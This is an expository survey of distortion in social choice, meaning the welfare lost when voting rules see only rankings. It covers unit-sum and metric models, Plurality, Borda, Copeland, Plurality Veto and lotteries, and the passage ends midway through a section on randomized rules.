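# Distortion in social choice: how much welfare is lost when only rankings are known

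## What distortion measures, and how large it is for normalized utilities

Distortion measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose because voters report only how they rank the options, not how strongly they prefer them. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 with software agents in mind, which can put an exact number on every option but still have to choose one by voting. Most later work is about people, who find ranking options much easier than putting numbers on them.

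The setting has $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, which may be candidates, budget projects or sites for a clinic. Each voter $i$ has a utility $u_i(a) \ge 0$ for each alternative $a$. These utilities are the voter's cardinal preferences, and they can show, for example, that one alternative is twice as good as another. The ballot records only the ranking that follows from them, such as $a$ above $b$ above $c$, which is the voter's ordinal preference. The social welfare of an alternative is the sum of all voters' utilities for it, $\mathrm{sw}(a) = \sum_i u_i(a)$. A voting rule takes all $n$ rankings, together called a profile, and returns one winner if it is deterministic or a lottery if it is randomized. A lottery gives each alternative a probability of winning and is judged by its expected social welfare.

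Many different sets of utilities lead to the same rankings, and distortion takes the least favourable of them. For a rule $f$, with $\sigma$ standing for a profile,

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\sigma}\ \sup_{u \text{ consistent with } \sigma}\ \frac{\max_a \mathrm{sw}(a)}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sw}(f(\sigma))]}.$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always chooses the alternative with the highest welfare. With a distortion of 4, the chosen alternative provides at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare, whatever utilities produced the ballots.

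### A tie between two alternatives

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives the smallest interesting case. Half the voters prefer $a$ to $b$, and the other half prefer $b$ to $a$. The rankings tie, but a deterministic rule must pick one candidate, say $a$. Suppose that $a$'s supporters hardly care, with utilities (1/2, 1/2) for $a$ and $b$, while $b$'s supporters care a great deal, with utilities (0, 1). Then $a$ has welfare $n/4$ and $b$ has $3n/4$, so picking $a$ loses a factor of 3. A rule that picks $b$ does no better in the worst case, because the mirror-image utilities produce the same tie and make $b$ the wrong choice by the same factor.

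Three is also the largest distortion majority rule can have here, provided each voter's two utilities add up to 1. The winner has at least $n/2$ supporters, each of whom values it at 1/2 or more, so its welfare is at least $n/4$. Total welfare across the two alternatives is $n$, so the loser's is at most $3n/4$. On the tied profile, a fair coin reduces the distortion to 1.5, because its expected welfare is $n/2$ and the better alternative's welfare is at most $3n/4$.

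Without a common scale for utilities, every deterministic rule has infinite distortion. Suppose that one of $b$'s supporters has a utility of a million for $b$ while nobody else's exceeds 1. The ballots are unchanged, but electing $a$ now loses a factor that grows with that single number, which has no upper limit. A lottery can keep distortion finite. A uniform draw elects the best alternative with probability $1/m$, so it never loses more than a factor of $m$. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, shows that no lottery improves on that order. In a profile where every alternative comes first on at least one ballot, some alternative has a probability of $1/m$ or less, and one of its supporters may have a utility far larger than everyone else's.

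The usual remedy is the unit-sum assumption, under which each voter's utilities add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues justify it as giving voters equal weight, since each has the same number of points to spread over the alternatives. It still assumes that one person's points can be compared with another's, and they concede that expected utility theory, which can recover a single person's utilities from their choices between gambles, offers little basis for such comparisons. Unit-sum is therefore better taken as a stipulation about influence, in the spirit of one person, one vote, than as a finding about how strongly anyone feels. It also gives a voter who likes two alternatives equally and has no use for the rest a utility of 1/2 for each, while a voter who likes only one has a utility of 1 for it. Under the rival unit-range convention, which sets each voter's favourite at 1 and least liked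 alternative at 0, all three of these utilities would be 1.

### Borda, Condorcet and Plurality

Unit-sum utilities make the loss finite for some deterministic rules, but not for the ones with the best reputation. Take three voters and four alternatives:

- voter 1: $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$
- voter 2: $c \succ b \succ d \succ a$
- voter 3: $d \succ b \succ a \succ c$

The Borda rule gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last, and elects the highest total. Alternative $b$ has 6 points and each of the others has 4. It also beats every rival two to one in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It looks like the obvious compromise. Yet the rankings are consistent with voters who value only their favourite, at 1, and everything else at 0. In that case $b$ has welfare 0 while $a$, $c$ and $d$ have 1 each. (If the ties at zero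 look like cheating, give each second choice a tiny positive utility and let it shrink; the ratio grows without limit.)

So the Borda rule has unbounded distortion, a result that Anshelevich and colleagues credit to Procaccia and Rosenschein. The same three ballots show that distortion is also unbounded for every rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, including the Copeland rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head wins. In fact, any deterministic rule has unbounded distortion if, on even one profile, it elects an alternative that nobody ranks first.

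Plurality, which counts only first places, never does that. Its distortion is at most $m^2$. Some alternative must come first on at least $n/m$ ballots, so the winner does too. A voter's favourite is worth at least $1/m$ to that voter, since the $m$ utilities add up to 1 and the favourite's is the largest. The winner's welfare is therefore at least $n/m^2$, and no alternative's welfare can exceed $n$, which gives the bound.

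The true figure is somewhat lower than the general bound. Suppose there are three alternatives, each ranked first by a third of the $n$ voters, and $a$ wins the tie. If $a$'s supporters are indifferent among the three, $a$ has welfare $n/9$. Alternative $b$ gets $n/3$ from its own supporters, $n/9$ from $a$'s, and $n/6$ from $c$'s if they like $b$ as much as $c$. The ratio of $b$'s welfare to $a$'s is then 5.5, compared with the general bound of 9.

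No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below the order of $m^2$, however. To see why, let $m$ be even, and let $m-2$ of the alternatives each come first for $n/(m-2)$ voters. The other two, $x$ and $y$, never come first. The supporters of half of these favourites rank $x$ second, and everyone else ranks $y$ second. Electing $x$ or $y$ risks a welfare of zero, as before, so the rule has to elect one of the favourites, say $t$, whose supporters rank $x$ second. Now suppose that $t$'s supporters are indifferent between all $m$ alternatives, that everyone who ranks $y$ second splits their utility evenly between their favourite and $y$, and that the remaining voters value only their favourite. Then $t$ has welfare $n/(m(m-2))$ and $y$ has at least $n/4$, so the distortion is at least $m(m-2)/4$, which is 20 with ten alternatives and 2,450 with a hundred.

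### Drawing the winner by lot

These constructions all depend on the winner being certain, because they then put all the utility on other alternatives. A lottery has no certain winner, and Boutilier and colleagues found a simple lottery that loses far less welfare.

Their lottery uses harmonic scores, in which an alternative gets 1 point for each voter who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to $1/m$ for each who ranks it last. With probability 1/2, the lottery draws an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws one with probability proportional to its harmonic score. The analysis relies on two facts.

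An alternative's welfare never exceeds its harmonic score. If voter $i$ ranks $a$ in position $k$, then $k$ alternatives are each worth at least $u_i(a)$ to that voter, and since the voter's utilities add up to 1, $u_i(a) \le 1/k$. The scores of all the alternatives add up to $n H_m$, where $H_m = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$.

Let $a$ be the best alternative and compare its score with $n\sqrt{H_m/m}$. If the score is at least that high, the tails branch alone elects $a$ with overall probability at least

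$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{n\sqrt{H_m/m}}{nH_m} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{mH_m}},$$

which secures that fraction of the best welfare. If the score is lower, then $a$'s welfare is lower too, below $n\sqrt{H_m/m}$. A uniform draw has expected welfare $n/m$, because the welfare of all the alternatives adds up to $n$, so the heads branch contributes at least $n/(2m)$. Dividing gives the same number again. The distortion is at most $2\sqrt{mH_m}$.

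With 100 alternatives, $H_{100}$ is about 5.19 and the bound is about 45.6. Any deterministic rule can lose a factor of 2,450 there.

Even the best lottery can lose a factor of at least $\sqrt m/3$. Suppose the voters form $\sqrt m$ equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives some group's favourite a probability of at most $1/\sqrt m$. Suppose that group values only its favourite and all other voters are indifferent. That favourite then has welfare of at least $n/\sqrt m$, while the lottery's expected welfare is at most $3n/m$.

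Boutilier and colleagues came within a very small factor of that order with a more intricate rule, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) closed the gap using the stable lottery, a tool from committee elections. A stable lottery is a random committee of $k$ alternatives such that, for any outside alternative, the expected number of voters who prefer it to every committee member is below $n/k$. With $k = \sqrt m$, the rule draws such a committee half the time and picks a member at random; the other half, it draws uniformly from all the alternatives. On average, fewer than $n/\sqrt m$ voters prefer the best alternative to the whole committee, and the uniform draw compensates for their loss to within a factor of order $\sqrt m$. Every other voter likes some member at least as much as the best alternative, and that member has a $1/\sqrt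 m$ chance of being picked from the committee. Adding the two parts gives a distortion of at most $2\sqrt m$, or 20 with 100 alternatives. The rule reaches the same order under unit-range utilities, so this result, at least, does not depend on the choice of scale. *Distortion in Online Voting* (November 2026) still gives $\sqrt m$ as the optimal order.

The harmonic lottery still has the advantage that voters cannot raise their expected utility by misreporting their rankings. Its distortion is of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$, the lowest possible order among rules with this property.

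Orders of magnitude are of little use for an election with four candidates, though. *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, gives exact figures for small cases. The positional rules in the table give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, as Borda and Plurality do.

| Largest possible loss, by number of alternatives | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
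| Best deterministic positional rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Half uniform, half harmonic draw | 1.71 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| Draw in proportion to Borda score | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Draw in proportion to harmonic score | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best draw in proportion to positional score | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No lottery of any kind can guarantee less than | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

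For five alternatives, the general bound on the half-and-half lottery's distortion is about 6.8, more than twice its true worst case. The plain harmonic draw is better at this size, but the half-and-half lottery is better once $m$ is large enough.

The same paper also gives a faster way to find the lottery with the smallest worst-case loss for the ballots actually cast. Boutilier and colleagues had shown how to find it with a linear program that has on the order of $nm^2$ variables, but the newer program needs only about $nm$. It can be smaller because, for any lottery, some worst case has each voter giving $1/r$ to each of their top $r$ alternatives and nothing to the others, with $r$ varying from voter to voter. All unit-sum utilities that fit a ranking are weighted averages of utilities of this form, and the problem is linear in each voter's utilities when the lottery and target ratio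 are fixed, so no other utilities can be worse. In tests with 1,000 voters and 30 to 50 alternatives, the new program mostly ran 10 to 30 times faster. With 60 alternatives, it finished in under 150 seconds on instances where the old one had usually not finished after three hours.

### Asking voters for a little more

Part of the loss arises because ballots record only rankings, and asking voters for a few utilities as well can recover much of it. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that can also ask each voter a few questions of the form "what is this alternative worth to you?" A deterministic rule that asks each voter about their favourite and elects the alternative with the highest total revealed utility loses at most a factor of $m$, even without normalization. With on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions per voter, the loss falls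 to a constant factor. If the answers are off by up to a constant factor, only the constants in these bounds get worse.

*Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) shows that with a small fixed number $\lambda$ of questions per voter, the best achievable loss is of order $\min(n,m)^{1/\lambda}$, again with no normalization. Two questions per voter therefore do as well, up to constants, as the best lottery does with rankings and the unit-sum assumption.

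Instead of ranking the alternatives, voters can sort them into utility bands. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, analysed such ballots with $t$ utility thresholds, under unit-sum utilities. Their deterministic rule replaces each utility by the lower end of its band and elects the alternative with the highest total. Its distortion is at most $2(2m)^{1/t}$. With one threshold, this bound is $4m$, or $2\sqrt m$ if the rule may use chance. With 100 alternatives, eight thresholds guarantee distortion below 4.

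It is less clear that anyone could fill in such a ballot. In that example, the top threshold is about half of a voter's total utility and the bottom one is half a percent, and few people know which of a hundred options reach half a percent.

### Worst cases and averages

Plurality achieves the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules, yet few social choice theorists would recommend it. It ignores everything on the ballot below the first choice, and it suffers from the spoiler effect, in which a candidate with no chance of winning takes first-place votes from a similar one and so hands the election to a third. Borda and Copeland make far better use of the rankings but have infinite distortion. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) says that such counterintuitive findings have limited the framework's influence on the design of real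 voting systems.

That is a fair complaint about using distortion to rank deterministic rules under unit-sum utilities, but it is less damaging to other uses of distortion. With ten alternatives, Plurality's $m^2$ bound guarantees 1 percent of the best possible welfare, and no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 5 percent, so ranking first among these rules is a weak reason to recommend one. The result is more useful for showing that rankings do not hold enough information to choose one winner safely when utilities can take any shape. The table also suggests that Borda scores hold some useful information, since drawing a winner with probability proportional to them loses at most a factor of 3.15 with five alternatives. The Borda rule does badly because it puts all the probability on the top scorer.

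The disagreement is about which utilities to worry about. Borda fails on the three-voter profile only if voters value their second choice at almost nothing, no more than their last. Counting first places would be sensible for such voters, but if they are rare, a measure determined entirely by this case will mislead. Alipour and Goyal show that random noise in people's choices is enough to bring the losses of Borda and Copeland below Plurality's.

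Average-case measures start from the other end. Social utility efficiency, which goes back to work by Robert Weber in the 1970s, assumes a probability distribution over utilities and asks how much of the possible gain over a random winner a rule delivers:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sw}(\text{winner})] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sw}(\text{random})]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sw}(\text{best})] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sw}(\text{random})]}.$$

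Always electing the best alternative scores 100 percent, and picking at random scores 0. By this sort of standard, Borda does very well. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if voters' utilities are independent draws from a distribution that treats all alternatives alike, the rule with the highest expected welfare gives each place on the ballot points equal to the expected utility of the alternative ranked there. For utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected utility in place $k$ is $(m+1-k)/(m+1)$. These values are evenly spaced, so the resulting rule is Borda. In 2025, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods in simulations that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions, and found Borda and the Condorcet methods at the top and Plurality well below them.

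An average is the better guide for someone who is choosing a rule for many ordinary elections and has a decent idea of what the voters are like. But it is only as accurate as the assumed distribution, and it can obscure a rare, very large loss of welfare. Distortion needs no such assumption, so it suits a designer who knows nothing about the population or who wants to know how much a more detailed ballot would help. It can also be computed for the ballots actually cast, which makes it less pessimistic because the worst case is then taken only over the utilities consistent with those rankings.

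One can also restrict the allowed utilities while still measuring the worst case. If voters and alternatives are points in a space and voters prefer closer alternatives, the worst-case loss is bounded by a constant, regardless of the number of alternatives.

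## Metric distortion: rules that name one winner

Political scientists have long used spatial models of voting, in which voters prefer the candidates whose positions are closest to their own. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, applied this idea to distortion. In their model, every voter and every alternative is a point in a space, and the distance $d(i,a)$ measures how bad electing alternative $a$ is for voter $i$. Distance can stand for political disagreement or, if the vote is about where to build a clinic, for travel. Voters rank the alternatives from nearest to farthest, and the voting rule is given only those rankings. The space can have any shape and any number of dimensions, provided that distances are non-negative, are the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$,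 which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

The social cost of an alternative is $\mathrm{sc}(a) = \sum_i d(i,a)$, and a good rule keeps it small. Metric distortion is therefore the cost incurred divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\sigma}\ \sup_{d \text{ consistent with } \sigma}\ \frac{\mathrm{sc}(f(\sigma))}{\min_a \mathrm{sc}(a)}.$$

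Distances need no normalization. Doubling all of them leaves the ratio unchanged, and the triangle inequality prevents one voter's stakes from growing while everyone else's stay small. Suppose one of $b$'s supporters stands exactly at $b$, a million units from $a$. Then every supporter of $a$ is at least half a million units from $b$, so electing $b$ would also leave them far from the winner. The model still compares one person's costs with another's, since a unit of distance counts the same for everyone. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2016) explicitly assume such comparisons in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*.

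### Why 3 is the limit, and when a majority is enough

An example with two voters and two candidates shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. One voter prefers $a$, the other prefers $b$, and the rule names one of them, say $a$. Suppose $b$'s supporter is located exactly at $b$, at distance 2 from $a$, and $a$'s supporter is halfway between the two candidates (or slightly closer to $a$, to avoid a tie). The voters' total distance is $2 + 1 = 3$ to $a$ but only $0 + 1 = 1$ to $b$. If the rule names $b$ instead, swapping the candidates' positions and supporters gives the same ratio. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, describes the distances as chosen by an adversary who already knows the winner. With a lottery, the adversary doesn't know the winner in advance, and lotteries can get below 3.

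A majority is enough to guarantee 3. Let a share $s$ of the $n$ voters prefer the winner $w$ to a rival $x$. Each of these voters is at least as close to $w$ as to $x$, so each is at least $d(w,x)/2$ away from $x$, and therefore $\mathrm{sc}(x) \ge \frac{sn}{2}\, d(w,x)$. Switching from $x$ to $w$ costs them nothing extra, and it costs each of the others at most $d(w,x)$ extra. Together,

$$\frac{\mathrm{sc}(w)}{\mathrm{sc}(x)} \le 1 + \frac{(1-s)\,n\,d(w,x)}{\frac{sn}{2}\,d(w,x)} = \frac{2}{s} - 1.$$

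If half the voters prefer $w$ to another alternative, the total distance from voters to $w$ is at most 3 times the total distance to that alternative. If two thirds prefer $w$, it is at most twice as large. A Condorcet winner has a majority against every rival, including the best one, so its total distance is at most 3 times the optimum.

The formula above can give too high a bound when majorities form a cycle. Goel and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which three voters rank $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$. Every candidate loses to another by two to one. If $a$ wins, only a third of the voters prefer it to $c$, so the formula gives a bound of 5. The true worst case is 3, with a total cost of 6 for $a$ against 2 for $c$. The formula's bound gets much worse with more candidates, because in a cycle of $m$ candidates each can lose to some rival by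 $m-1$ votes to 1. Any rule with a small constant bound must therefore use more than the vote between its winner and the best alternative.

### From 2m − 1 to 3

Plurality and Borda both have a distortion of $2m-1$, which is 19 with ten alternatives. The upper bound follows from the same formula, because under either rule at least $1/m$ of the voters prefer the winner to any given rival. Under Plurality, at least that many voters rank the winner first. Under Borda, compare the winner $w$ with a rival $x$. Each voter who prefers $x$ gives it at least one point more than $w$, and each voter who prefers $w$ gives it at most $m-1$ points more than $x$, so $w$ can match $x$'s total only if at least $1/m$ of the voters prefer $w$. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl gave examples that reach $2m-1$ for both rules. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first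 places and transfers those ballots, has much lower distortion, but it still grows with $m$. In their survey, Anshelevich and colleagues put it between the orders of $\sqrt{\log m}$ and $\log m$.

Copeland, whose distortion is infinite with unit-sum utilities, has a metric distortion of 5. Its winner $w$ may lose to the best alternative $x$, but then some third alternative $y$ loses to $w$ and beats $x$. Applying the majority bound twice would give only $3 \times 3 = 9$. The bound of 5 comes from considering where $y$ is. If $y$ is at least as far from $x$ as $w$ is, then at least half the voters prefer $y$ to $x$ and are therefore at least $d(w,x)/2$ from $x$. This makes $\mathrm{sc}(x)$ at least $n\,d(w,x)/4$. Choosing $w$ instead of $x$ adds at most $d(w,x)$ to each voter's distance, so the ratio is at most 5. If $y$ is closer to $x$ than $w$ is, voters who rank $x \succ w \succ y$ cannot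 be located at $x$, since they would then be closer to $y$ than to $w$. These voters also add to $\mathrm{sc}(x)$, and a more careful count again gives 5.

That left a gap between 3 and 5. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl conjectured that Ranked Pairs would close it by achieving 3. This rule goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest, keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle, and elects the alternative left unbeaten. It achieves 3 when no majority cycle has more than four members. But Goel and colleagues built elections in which its distortion is at least 5, and Kempe then showed that its distortion grows like $\sqrt m$, which makes it worse than Copeland.

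Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, were the first to get the distortion below 5. The proof for Copeland's rule uses only who wins each head-to-head contest, and they improved on its bound by also using the margins. Their rule elects a candidate $w$ such that, for every rival $x$, either at least 38.2 percent of voters prefer $w$ to $x$, or there is some $y$ such that at least 38.2 percent prefer $w$ to $y$ and at least 61.8 percent prefer $y$ to $x$. Such a candidate always exists, and its distortion is at most $2 + \sqrt 5$, about 4.236. They also found a condition, stated in terms of matchings, that guarantees a distortion of at most 3 for any candidate who meets it. They checked by computer that some candidate meets it in every election with at most 14 voters and candidates combined, but could not prove this in general.

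Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved the conjecture in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, using a simpler and stronger condition. A candidate $w$ meets this condition if voters can be paired with voters, one to one, so that each voter $i$ likes $w$ at least as much as the favourite of the voter paired with $i$. Their rule, Plurality Matching, elects any candidate that meets the condition.

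By Hall's theorem on matchings, candidate $w$ fails this condition exactly when some group of voters is larger than the total number of first-place votes for $w$ and the candidates that at least one member of the group ranks below $w$. For example, a candidate whom 60 percent of voters rank last always fails, because those voters rank nobody below the candidate, who can have at most 40 percent of the first-place votes.

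It is not obvious that some candidate always passes. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove it by contradiction, starting from the smallest election in which every candidate fails. They take the candidate with the largest blocking coalition, then remove that coalition and every candidate that at least one of its members ranks no higher than the blocked candidate. The remaining election is smaller, so some candidate passes in it. They then show that no coalition in the full election can block this candidate either. To make the induction work, they had to prove the result for arbitrary weights on voters and candidates.

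### Plurality Veto

Plurality Matching finds its winner by testing candidates for a matching, which would be hard to explain to voters. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022), in *Plurality Veto*, replaced the search with a short procedure:

1. Each voter gives one point to their favourite. Candidates with no points are out.
2. The voters take turns, in any order. Each removes one point from their least favourite among the candidates still standing, and a candidate whose points run out is eliminated.
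3. The last candidate standing wins.

On the three-voter profile from the previous section, $a$, $c$ and $d$ start with one point each. The Condorcet winner, $b$, starts with none and is eliminated before the vetoes begin. Voter 1 ranks $d$ last and eliminates it. Voter 2 eliminates $a$. Only $c$ is left, so voter 3 has to remove its point, and $c$ wins.

The proof that this never loses more than a factor of 3 takes a few lines. Let $w$ be the winner and $e_i$ the candidate from whom voter $i$ removes a point. Since $w$ was still standing when voter $i$'s turn came, $i$ likes $w$ at least as much as $e_i$. Every candidate loses exactly as many points as it received, so each veto can be matched with a different voter's first-place point: $e_i$ is the favourite of some voter $M(i)$, and no two vetoes share the same voter. Write $\mathrm{top}(j)$ for voter $j$'s favourite. For any alternative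 $x$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{sc}(w) &\le \sum_i d(i, e_i) \le \sum_i \big( d(i,x) + d(x, e_i) \big) \\
&= \mathrm{sc}(x) + \sum_j d(x, \mathrm{top}(j)) \\
&\le \mathrm{sc}(x) + \sum_j \big( d(j,x) + d(j,\mathrm{top}(j)) \big) \le 3\,\mathrm{sc}(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the matching to replace the vetoed candidates with the voters' favourites. The last step holds because no voter is farther from their favourite than from $x$. Gkatzelis and colleagues had used the same chain of inequalities for Plurality Matching and noticed that it gives a better bound when voters have clear favourites. If each voter's favourite is at most $\alpha$ times as far away as any other candidate, the bound falls to $2 + \alpha$. It is 2 when a group elects one of its own members, because everyone's distance to themselves is zero.

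A distortion of 3 is the best guarantee over all elections, but on a particular profile, a rule that achieves it may not elect the safest candidate. On the three-voter profile, $b$ beats every rival two to one, so its total distance from the voters is at most twice the minimum. Plurality Veto elects $c$, whose total distance can be three times the minimum. Suppose voter 1's distances to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, voter 2's are all 1, and voter 3's are 1, 1, 3 and 1. These distances are consistent with the ballots (with ties) and satisfy the triangle inequality, and they add up to 2 for $b$ and 6 for $c$.

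The order of the vetoes also affects who wins. If voter 3 goes second instead of last, $a$ wins, and if the order is 2, 3, 1, $d$ wins. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, call this a fatal flaw for practical use, because a rule should not treat two voters differently. They instead have all voters veto at once. Each voter drains points at a steady rate from their least favourite remaining candidate, and a candidate with no points drops out only when some voter opposes it. This version treats voters alike and still guarantees distortion at most 3. On the three-voter profile it produces a four-way tie that includes $b$, and one more voter who ranks $b$ first would break the tie in $b$'s favour.

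The bound of 3 extends from single winners to complete rankings, such as a waiting list or an order of priority for funding. In *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026) let each voter weight the positions in the final ranking, with higher positions mattering at least as much as lower ones. If the rule takes these weights as input, filling the positions one at a time with a weighted version of Plurality Veto keeps the distortion at 3. If voters' weights differ and are not available to the rule, the best possible distortion grows in proportion to $m$, even after normalizing the weights.

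### Rules that see only pairwise vote shares

The Copeland rule and the rule of Munagala and Wang need only the share of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$, for each pair of options. One can estimate these shares by asking random people to compare two options. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that much of the human feedback used to train AI models has this form. Plurality Veto cannot run on such data, because pairwise shares do not show which option each voter ranks first.

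Charikar and colleagues proved that the missing information has a price. With pairwise shares alone, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3.1128, even with five candidates, and they found a rule that guarantees 3.9312. In August 2026, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, narrowed the range from both ends:

| Candidates | Best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee from pairwise shares |
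|---|---|
| up to 4 | exactly 3 |
| 5 or 6 | at most 3.3346 |
| 17 or more | at least 3.1828 |
| any number | at most $1 + 2\sqrt2 \approx 3.8284$ |

Lin and Wang prove their lower bound with a computer-assisted construction with 17 candidates. They use one table of pairwise shares that fits many different electorates. For each candidate the rule might elect, they give an electorate that fits the table and in which that candidate's total distance from the voters is at least 3.1828 times the minimum. The rule's only input is the table, so it elects the same candidate in all of these electorates.

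For the upper bound, their rule accepts a winner $w$ against a rival $x$ outright if at least 41.4 percent of voters prefer $w$. Otherwise it looks for a stand-in $k$ with enough support against $x$, and a chain of other candidates connecting $w$ to $k$. For each link from $a$ to $b$, the share of voters preferring $b$ to $w$ must be at most $\sqrt2$ times the share preferring $a$ to $k$. The proof uses only one link at a time, so the bound does not worsen as the chain gets longer, unlike in the $3 \times 3$ calculation for Copeland, where the loss grows with every link.

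Charikar and colleagues showed that asking people slightly more detailed questions helps. With rules based on how people vote within groups of $k$ candidates, the distortion can be brought back towards 3 as $k$ grows. People only need to name their favourite and least favourite in each group, not rank the whole group.

### How much the metric assumption rules out

The triangle inequality is a claim about how strongly people feel. For any two voters $i$ and $j$ and any two alternatives $x$ and $y$, it implies

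$$d(j,y) \le d(j,x) + d(i,x) + d(i,y).$$

So if one person likes both $x$ and $y$, and another likes $x$, the second person cannot strongly dislike $y$. This is plausible for candidates on a political spectrum, but wrong for a group ordering lunch, where one person enjoys both the salad and the peanut noodles and another enjoys the salad but is allergic to peanuts. If each person is at distance 1 from the dishes they enjoy, the model puts the allergic person at a distance of at most 3 from the noodles.

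Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl show that every possible profile of rankings fits some metric. The metric assumption therefore restricts only the strengths of preferences, so ranked ballots alone cannot show that it is false. Testing it requires data on those strengths.

Part of the improvement over unit-sum utilities also comes from counting costs instead of welfare, rather than from the triangle inequality. The Condorcet winner $b$ had infinite distortion in the previous section because voters might value only their favourite. In the metric model, such voters are at distance 0 from their favourite and 1 from everything else, so $b$ costs 3 and $a$ costs 2, a ratio of 1.5. The preferences are the same, but the welfare ratio divides by $b$'s welfare, which is zero, while the cost ratio also counts the two voters whom $a$ would disappoint. A metric distortion of 3 is therefore not directly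 comparable with a welfare distortion of 3.

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, accept that distances cannot perfectly describe most real situations, though they cite evidence that spatial models can fit better than other models of preference. Their stronger defence is that the guarantee holds in every metric space consistent with the rankings, so a designer does not have to know which issues matter, how many there are, or where anyone stands on them. This is a good answer to someone who doubts a particular map of opinion, such as a line from left to right, but it does not help with the peanut allergy, which no map can represent.

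However, a designer who is unsure which model applies can choose a rule with guarantees in both. Kizilkaya and Kempe report that a variant of Plurality Veto, found by Gkatzelis and others in 2023, has constant metric distortion and distortion of order $m^2$ under unit-sum utilities, which is the best order a deterministic rule can achieve under those utilities.

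## Metric distortion: rules that draw the winner by lottery

In the example with two voters who disagree about two candidates, any deterministic rule can lose a factor of 3, because the total distance may be 3 for the winner and 1 for the other candidate. A coin flip has an expected total distance of 2, so it loses only a factor of 2, whichever candidate is better. No lottery can guarantee a smaller factor on these ballots, because one candidate must win with probability at least 1/2, and that candidate's total distance may be 3.

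Random Dictatorship extends the coin flip to any election: draw a voter at random and elect their favourite. Its distortion is $3 - 2/n$, a result that Charikar and colleagues credit to Elliot Anshelevich and John Postl. To see why, compare the winner with any alternative $x$. If the rule draws voter $j$, then every other voter $i$ has

$$d(i,\mathrm{top}(j)) \le d(i,x) + d(j,x) + d(j,\mathrm{top}(j)) \le d(i,x) + 2\,d(j,x),$$

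while $j$'s own distance to the winner is at most $d(j,x)$. Adding this up over all voters and averaging over the draw gives $(3-2/n)\,\mathrm{sc}(x)$.

That figure is an average over the draw, and a single draw can be much worse. Suppose candidates $x$ and $y$ are two units apart. Of 100 voters, 99 are located at $x$, and the last is halfway between the two candidates and ranks $y$ first. The total distance is 1 for $x$ and 199 for $y$. Random Dictatorship elects $y$ with probability 1/100, so the expected total is 2.98, which equals $3-2/n$ for $n=100$.

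Ashish Goel, Anilesh Krishnaswamy and Kamesh Munagala conjectured that every election has a lottery with a distortion of at most 2. In 2021, Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy disproved this with a seven-candidate election that forces a distortion of at least 2.0631. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan independently disproved it the same year with elections whose lower bound approaches 2.1126 as the number of candidates grows. In November 2026, *Distortion in Online Voting* still listed 2.1126 as the best lower bound.

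### Maximal lotteries

Getting below 3 was hard because two large families of rules cannot do it, even with a lottery.

Some rules, including Random Dictatorship and Plurality Veto, always elect some voter's favourite. Suppose each of $n$ voters has a different favourite and ranks $x$ second. If $x$ is at distance 1 from every voter, and each favourite is at distance 1 from its supporter and 3 from everyone else, then the total distance from the voters is $n$ for $x$ but $3n-2$ for any candidate these rules can elect.

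The other family of rules uses only pairwise vote shares. A variant of the two-candidate example replaces the distant candidate with many clones, all at the same point. Half the voters are at $x$ and rank it first. The other half are midway between $x$ and the clones and rank $x$ last, and all voters order the clones at random. Every pair of candidates is tied, so the rule cannot identify $x$ from pairwise data. With so many candidates, any lottery must give at least one of them a very small probability. If that candidate is $x$, the lottery's distortion is nearly 3.

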